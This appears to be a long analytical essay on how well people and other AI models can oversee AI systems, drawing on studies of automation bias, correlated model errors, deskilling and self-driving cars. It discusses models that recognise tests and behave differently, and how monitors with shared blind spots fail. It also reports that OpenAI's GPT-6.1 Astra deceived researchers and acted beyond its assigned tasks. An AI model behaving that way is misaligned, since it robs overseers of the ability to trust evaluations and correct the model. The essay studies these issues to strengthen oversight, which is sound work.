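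*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models are as regular as machines. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it tried each of the four variants four times. The five best averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent.

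Some drop was inevitable, because small error rates add up. A model with an independent 3 percent chance of error on each try would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The real models did better because their errors tended to recur on the same questions.

A more troubling result is that a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail close variants of it. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any errors had them on only one of the four variants, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. An overseer could have seen 18 correct answers in a row with no warning that the model would make errors on the fourth variant. In one group, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant, although the researchers had checked that it followed the same logic as the others.

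Overseers also cannot rely on their own sense of what is difficult. In the Google study, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found counting objects easy, which the models often got wrong. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares students' and models' marks on 18 Vietnamese exams and finds no detectable agreement about which exams were hard. Students averaged 4.78 out of 10 in mathematics, their hardest exam, while one model scored a perfect 10. A manager who checked the AI's work only on tasks that people find hard might miss many of its errors.

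The Google study probably makes models look more erratic than they are in general, because it includes only questions that some model had already failed and that would seem absurd to get wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so a firm that uses AI only for text would see fewer such lapses. Individual volunteers made mistakes too, getting about 91 percent of the original questions right, which is below the best models' score on a single try.

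The gaps are also shrinking. GPT-6 Astra scored 83 percent on the strict measure, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent. But a new model may have different gaps, so overseers would have to look for gaps again after each replacement.

Past performance is still useful evidence about AI. A model that has been right 97 percent of the time will probably be right next time. But an overseer with limited time needs to know which cases make up the other 3 percent, and the record does not show that. Carrier crews could usually learn which conditions were dangerous, since night landings and heavy seas were harder for everyone.

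### Behaviour that depends on being tested

Learning by observation also assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Recent system cards, which are developers' reports on new models, describe signs that some models can recognise a test and may behave differently because of it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is untrustworthy, meaning it would misbehave in 1 in 100 situations that allow it. The developer runs 300 tests and sees no misbehaviour.

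- If an untrustworthy model could not recognise tests, it would have only a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. The clean record should lower the developer's estimate from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent.
- If it recognised 99 percent of the tests and behaved well in those, it would have a 97 percent chance of passing them all. The same clean record should lower the estimate only to 9.7 percent.

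In the second case the developer has learned almost nothing, and thousands more tests of the same kind would add little.

Makers can design a machine to perform better during inspections than in normal use, though reactors do not do this. In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched on the full pollution controls for the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars had passed laboratory tests for years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

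The equivalent for AI is to keep monitoring a model after its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* includes such monitoring, both inside the company and among customers. But Volkswagen's cars polluted on every trip, so anyone with the right equipment could detect it. If a model misbehaved only when a rare opportunity arose, monitors might find nothing until then, which would be too late if the failure couldn't be undone. Volkswagen's engineers had also written the deception into the software, where investigators could look for it. A model could learn to deceive in a similar way during training without anyone intending it, and investigators would have no such code to find.

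Human adversaries are a closer precedent for AI oversight than machines are. Tax auditors and weapons inspectors deal with people who behave well when watched. They make surprise visits, compare records from separate sources and reward informants. These methods catch many cheats and deter others, and societies function even though some cheats escape. That record is a reasonable basis for hope about frequent, moderate misconduct by AI, but a poor one where a single successful act would be intolerable.

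The evidence from system cards is also limited. A model that recognises a test may respond differently simply because the situation looks artificial, not because it is hiding anything. Its test results would still be a poor sample of its ordinary behaviour.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

If people cannot check everything themselves, they can use one AI model to check another. This works best if the two models make different mistakes, because Sagan's warning about redundancy applies.

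Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, questioned whether separately written programs fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, reported on 27 versions that programmers at two universities wrote from one specification. Each was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input much more often than they would have by chance. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes in how the teams worked would not reduce these shared failures much.

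Copies of a single AI model are an extreme case, since they have identical weaknesses. One might expect models from different companies to differ more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, comparing the answers that pairs gave when both were wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions.

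| Study | Measure of shared error | AI models | Comparison |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Kim and colleagues | How often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer | 60% | 33% by chance |
| Kohli | Number of independent votes that a panel is worth | 2.2–2.5 out of 9 | 4.0–5.8 out of 10 for people |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Average correlation between forecasting errors | 0.77 | 0.1–0.3 among people |

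The figures for people are rougher than those for models. Kohli estimated his figure for people from pooled answers, and the one for forecasting comes from an earlier publication. But all three studies found that models share far more errors than independent judges would.

Kohli uses the same formula as for related past cases, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). In one of his datasets the average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine models worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent. Some of those "errors" may be matters of opinion, because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people. But he found a similar lack of independence on a test with fixed answers.

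A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong one. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

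An obvious remedy is to pair models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues found that this helped less than people assume, and their formula shows why. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each checker accepts a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose each checker accepts 20 percent of false claims:

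| Each checker's error rate | Correlation | Chance that both accept a false claim |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

With one type of probe, Gorbett and his colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Choosing a different family lowers the risk only slightly, while halving each checker's error rate cuts it by more than half. In their data, mixing families reduced shared errors from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with that probe but raised them from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

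More accurate checkers therefore help a lot. But Kim and his colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. As models improve, they should make fewer mistakes in total, but a second model may catch a smaller share of them.

People may be more useful than other models for checking a model's work because they probably share fewer of its blind spots. In the Google study, the tasks that models got wrong were often ones that people found easy. This advantage disappears if the person accepts whatever the model says.

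### What AI offers that reactors did not

AI also has properties that would have made the older machines much easier to learn. Developers can copy a model exactly, so a thousand testers can study the same system at once. They can also apply a correction to every copy, whereas the Navy had to teach each new generation of sailors what it had learned from the Vincennes.

Investigators can also rerun an AI system's failure with one detail changed, whereas nobody could rerun the Three Mile Island accident with one valve in a different position. A developer who saved the model and its input can change one word of the input, run the model a hundred times, and see whether the error returns. This can reveal what triggers a failure even if nobody understands the mechanism inside the model.

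Large-scale testing is also easier with an AI model. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that statistical tests cannot show software to be reliable enough for people's lives to depend on it. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one machine. A million copies of an AI model could log the same hours in about four months. Copying would only save time, though. Someone would still have to supply realistic situations and judge the results, and a model that recognised the tests would make the results unreliable.

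Overseers can also question an AI system, which operators could not do with a reactor. But its answers are not always a reliable account of what it did, as the addition example shows, and it does not always warn overseers when it is wrong. In the Google study, Anthropic's models expressed some doubt in 39 percent of the cases they failed, Google's in 14 percent and OpenAI's in 7 percent.

Questions can still expose errors if overseers compare the answers. Gorbett and his colleagues asked models to judge opposite claims separately, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and an overseer can tell without knowing the right answer. In some of their tests, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11 percent were. The check cannot catch a model that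 consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

Disagreement between models also helps reviewers find errors. In Kohli's main dataset of 1,000 questions, all nine models agreed on 319 and were wrong on 29 of those. They disagreed on the other 681, and the majority was wrong on about 251. Someone who reviewed only the disputed questions would have seen about 90 percent of the panel's errors. However, they would have had to review two-thirds of the questions and would still have missed the 29 unanimous errors.

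AI can also do some of the investigating after a failure. The Google researchers had an AI model assign a cause to each of nearly 1,500 cases in which a model had failed a question. A model from another company, given the same cases, assigned the same cause 84 percent of the time. The researchers also spot-checked the results by hand. This let a small team study far more failures than it could have read closely. But because models share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people.

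### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, test results led OpenAI to drop its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The company had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal tests and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

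The OpenAI case supports the view that people can learn to oversee AI. OpenAI found the problem before customers had the model and cancelled a release planned for the following month. At Davis-Besse in 1977, an engineer recognised a similar warning, but his company did not act on it in time. The OpenAI case also shows that people who observe an opaque system carefully can still find dangerous behaviour in it.

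The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence about models that behave well under test, because that model misbehaved while OpenAI was testing it. Its failure cannot show how many other models passed with similar faults. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, but outsiders cannot tell from the release alone whether the company had removed the cause of the earlier model's deception or only the signs its tests could detect.

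## How well people oversee automation and AI when they try

The OpenAI staff who caught GPT-6.1 Astra deceiving them were testing it for faults, but most people who oversee a machine are also doing other work, such as writing software, treating a patient or driving to the office. Psychologists measured how well people notice automation failures in these conditions long before language models existed. Researchers have recently run similar tests on doctors and programmers who use AI.

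### Steady automation and rare targets

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system detected and handled most malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were catching far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those with the variable one.

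*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which 24 adults watched four gauges for faults with the help of an automated system. Every ten minutes, 16 faults appeared. The system caught 14 of them at its high setting and nine at its low setting, and left the rest to the person. For some people the setting varied, and for others it stayed the same. People with the variable system were soon catching more than 80 percent of the faults left to them, but the detection rate of people with the steady system stayed low for 100 minutes. Both groups had detected faults well in practice without the system's help, so the gap did not come from a difference in skill.

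Among people with a steady system, it made no significant difference whether the system caught 14 faults or nine. This fits poorly with Bainbridge's view that operators get worse as the machine gets better, though an experiment with so few people could easily have missed a moderate effect. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the system off without warning. People who had worked with the steady system then improved, but still did worse than the others.

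In the 1993 study, people whose only task was to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the system was. Giving overseers no other work may therefore help a great deal. But the sessions lasted only half an hour and failures were frequent, whereas someone monitoring an AI system for serious misbehaviour may go months without seeing any.

People also miss things more often when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in bags. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report a find.

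Experts have the same difficulty. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12 percent.

At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, a reviewer who checked 10,000 pieces of an AI system's work would miss 350 of 5,000 errors if half the pieces contained one, but 30 of 100 if one in 100 did. As with a machine that seldom needs human intervention, the total harm can fall even while the overseer misses a larger share of the errors.

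Airport security has a partial remedy. Some X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often and supervisors can measure how many they miss. An employer could plant errors in an AI system's work for the same reasons.

### Whether people notice an AI system's errors

Doctors have taken part in most of the careful experiments with AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered, while the researchers inserted errors into the other half's recommendations for three of the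 six cases.

Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent on a score for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 percent for those who received the errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with the errors.

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the misled group did as well on those three as the other group did, its first choice was right in about 62 percent of the cases with bad advice. That would mean the physicians resisted bad advice more often than they followed it, but made about four times as many mistakes as they would have with good advice. They were free to ignore ChatGPT, and about 70 percent of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

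The trial was small and used fictitious patients, and real AI systems are rarely wrong half the time. Every physician had some form of AI advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians would have done better without it.

Doctors can also fail to use correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. The median score was 76 percent for those who could use the language model GPT-4 and 74 percent for those with only ordinary reference tools. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians using it fell well short of what Gaube and colleagues call synergy. The trial didn't measure why, but some physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

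An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they found a median of 71 percent without it and 39 percent with it. They seem to have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that there was no cancer.

Psychologists usually call such errors automation bias, but people may be just as prone to them when the advice comes from a human. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. If people respond to both alike, some of the methods hospitals use to keep junior doctors from deferring to a mistaken consultant might work for AI too.

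The largest experiment on software comes from Anthropic, whose product Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs programs. In its manual mode, the agent asks permission before it takes an action such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test how people respond to dangerous requests, Anthropic used a research vendor to pay 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

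Anthropic gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, a model that blocks actions it judges risky. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The overlap between the two is also informative:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Having a person review every command after the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers refused only 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked.

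Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they may have assumed the vendor had made the environment safe. People guarding their own files might do better, but they would have to do several times better to match the classifier.

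Users do examine some decisions closely. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably come from preference rather than from finding an error. Still, the contrast with approval of individual actions suggests that people engage more with a few large choices than with many small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about human approval of every action seem well founded here.

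### What practice and training add

The operator argument holds only if people get better at noticing errors as they gain experience. Sánchez describes a mammography experiment that tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. They read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

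| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, though even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating in more than half of those cases. It made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at ordinary results could easily conclude that its senior radiologists were adding nothing.

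A simulation with 20 radiology residents supports the same conclusion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) compared junior and senior residents and found an odds ratio of 0.09 for automation bias among the senior residents. If junior residents followed bad advice half of the time, this ratio would mean that senior residents followed it about 8 percent of the time. The true effect could be much smaller, because the study had so few residents and used written cases instead of real images.

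In both studies, medical experience helped doctors form their own opinion, which they could use to check the machine's. Such knowledge remains useful when the model changes. Neither study tested whether doctors learn to spot AI's mistakes through years of working with it.

Courses on AI have had mixed results. The physicians in Pakistan had taken one and still followed bad advice. But as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse without the course. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models if they receive such training.

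Having people form their own judgment before they see the AI's may be cheaper than training them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI system if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Physicians did this too, especially when the recommendation came with an explanation from a language model. A hospital could require doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This would lose some of the time the AI saves, but it would keep the doctor's diagnosis as an independent second opinion.

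A February 2026 Anthropic study, which The Greek Courier reprints as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared new and experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

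These users may have learned to supervise well. They stopped approving each step, watched the work as a whole and stepped in when it went wrong, as the managers in the Berkeley studies did. Or they may have become complacent, as people did with the steady machine in the flight simulation. We can't tell which from the data, because Anthropic counted interruptions and not the errors that users caught or missed. The comparison also leaves out people who gave up on the product before their 750th session, perhaps because they were disappointed with it. And because manual approval was the default, some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken time to find the setting.

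Anthropic's experiment with testers gives some support to the less flattering reading, that people learn from a run of harmless requests that they can approve the next one. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, while those who met it after 50 or more requests refused it about 5 percent of the time. However, each tester met only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have been hasty from the beginning.

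Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled judgment help explain why practice does so little to improve oversight. A programmer who approves a harmless command gets no useful feedback on whether they checked it properly. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for a year or two, if ever.

### Whether skill decays

An overseer who can no longer do the work has little basis for judging how well a machine does it. The best-known evidence of this loss of skill, or deskilling, in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

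*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. After its introduction, the AI was on for some days and off for others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before its introduction to 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

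A drop of six percentage points within months is unlikely to be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It would be alarming if AI had caused it, but the doctors' working conditions changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres replaced the screening patients with patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long each examination took.

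The study's results for examinations done with AI are a reason for caution. In the months after AI arrived, doctors who had its help found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is also below the 28.4 percent they had found before it arrived. If the doctors had only become dependent on AI, one might expect them to do at least as well with it as they had before. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI. However, after adjustment, the gap between the assisted examinations and the earlier ones could be due to chance.

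A Norwegian trial then tested the idea differently, following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

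| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while using it on other days | After giving AI up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no significant change in skill. Among the experienced ones, three got worse and three got better. The result is precise enough to count against a large lasting effect. In Poland, exposure to AI was associated with a 31 percent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, while the Norwegian results for experienced doctors make a fall of more than about 24 percent unlikely. But the two trials measured different things, and the Norwegian figures would not capture a decline in finding very small growths.

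Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were switching back and forth, and on days without AI they may have searched as if it were still on. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and knew they had no AI to help them. If so, the Polish doctors were less attentive but not less skilled, and an employer could fix that more easily than a loss of skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI enough to lose any skill. It didn't improve their results, and some found its sounds irritating.

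AI may help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies afterward (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, 2025), but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

Other work also suggests that skill decay takes time and depends on the task. In a separate experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one part of the flight simulation for ten minutes at a time, and people resumed it with no significant loss. Airline pilots in simulators kept their handling skills but had trouble with the mental tasks that were normally automated. None of these studies followed people who had left the work to a machine for years, the situation that worried Bainbridge most.

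### Where the laboratory and the field disagree

Some field results are much better than one would expect from the experiments. The largest is from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram, and most of the low-risk ones went to a single radiologist. Sánchez reports that AI support cut the reading work by 44 percent and raised cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

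Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76). Higher detection would mean little if radiologists were also trusting the AI when it missed cancers, but those missed cancers would tend to surface before the next screening. Radiologists in Sweden worked with AI without measurable harm to patients, even though radiologists in the laboratory followed bad suggestions most of the time.

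How often the AI was wrong explains much of the conflict. In the experiment with 27 radiologists, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, and at that rate the inexperienced readers would get about 62 percent of cases right. If only 2 percent were wrong and the readers responded in the same way, they would get about 78.5 percent right, barely less than with a perfect AI. The experiment measured how people respond to an error, while the Swedish trial measured the results of the whole arrangement, so an overseer could be nearly useless at catching errors in both.

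The Swedish record is therefore good evidence for using AI where occasional mistakes are tolerable, as they already were in breast screening, but much weaker evidence that people could stop an AI system whose rare errors would be catastrophic.

A field trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists tested more directly whether doctors deferred to it. If doctors were copying the chatbot, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who had not seen its assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports that a classifier could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and that they did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is reassuring, but doctors and a good chatbot will often agree, and copying would not change the notes when they do. The trial did not include planted errors to test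 whether the doctors would catch them.

People can also perform worse in the field than in the laboratory. The American radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers in their daily work but only 12 percent in a test session. Because errors are rare in practice, experiments with many errors make people look more vigilant, and their reliance on AI more harmful, than they are. A test meant to predict how well people will oversee AI should use a realistic error rate, which makes it slow and expensive. Training can also be unrealistic, as when Patriot crews practiced against frequent threats and then operated among many friendly aircraft.

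Randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy found large benefits that studies of ordinary practice have often failed to reproduce. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may exaggerate the benefit because doctors in them use AI for some patients and not for others. If exposure to AI makes these doctors less attentive without it, the detection rate in the comparison group will be unusually low. The Norwegian results leave it uncertain how often that happens.

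### Drivers who supervise and cars that drive alone

Companies have taken two approaches to making automated driving safe. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steer and control the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

In April 2024 the US road-safety regulator closed an investigation of 956 reported crashes involving Autopilot. About half were unrelated to the system or lacked enough data. The regulator found that in 211 of the other 467, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It concluded that Tesla's system made it too easy for drivers to stop paying attention. Tesla had already recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger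 warnings, but crashes continued, and the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

These figures include only failures, and nobody knows how many crashes Tesla drivers prevented by taking over in time. Tesla's own published comparisons show far fewer crashes per mile with the system on. But drivers use it largely on motorways, where crashes are less frequent anyway, and the comparison group includes many older cars.

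With practice, drivers seem to learn about the road and also how to satisfy a car's attention reminders, which is a different skill from monitoring the car. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles. They learned to respond to the reminders quickly enough to stop them from escalating, and many then went back to looking away or using their phones.

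Paid supervisors can fail in the same way. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the driver whose job was to watch the road was looking at a phone.

Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, had run into this problem years earlier. In 2013 it let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on motorways, and told them to stay alert. Cameras recorded some of them napping, putting on make-up or using their phones while the cars travelled at up to 56 miles an hour. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had abandoned the product for this reason and decided to build cars that needed no driver.

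Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 these cars had driven more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. That is a difference of 841 crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo reports 95 percent fewer, a difference of 55, which implies about three instead of 58.

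The data come from Waymo, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research was peer-reviewed and that Waymo reports crashes to federal authorities. Quartz also mentions analysts' objection that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The record is too short to say much about deaths alone. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 90 million miles, and at that rate 270 million miles would produce only about three.

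A large part of this safety comes from removing the driver who was supposed to pay attention. Waymo's passengers are not trained to supervise the car and do not steer it. People still oversee the system, but at other times and from other places. Trained test drivers watched the cars during development, engineers study near misses and change the software, and remote staff can respond when a car requests help in an uncertain situation. None of them has to notice a hazard within two seconds after an uneventful hour.

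Waymo could make this change because a car can usually reach a safe state on its own, by slowing down and stopping, and because a crash is easy to recognise. Waymo could also limit the cars to streets it had mapped and add cities one at a time. An AI agent that manages a company's accounts has a much less obvious safe state, and its worst mistakes may be harder to recognise.
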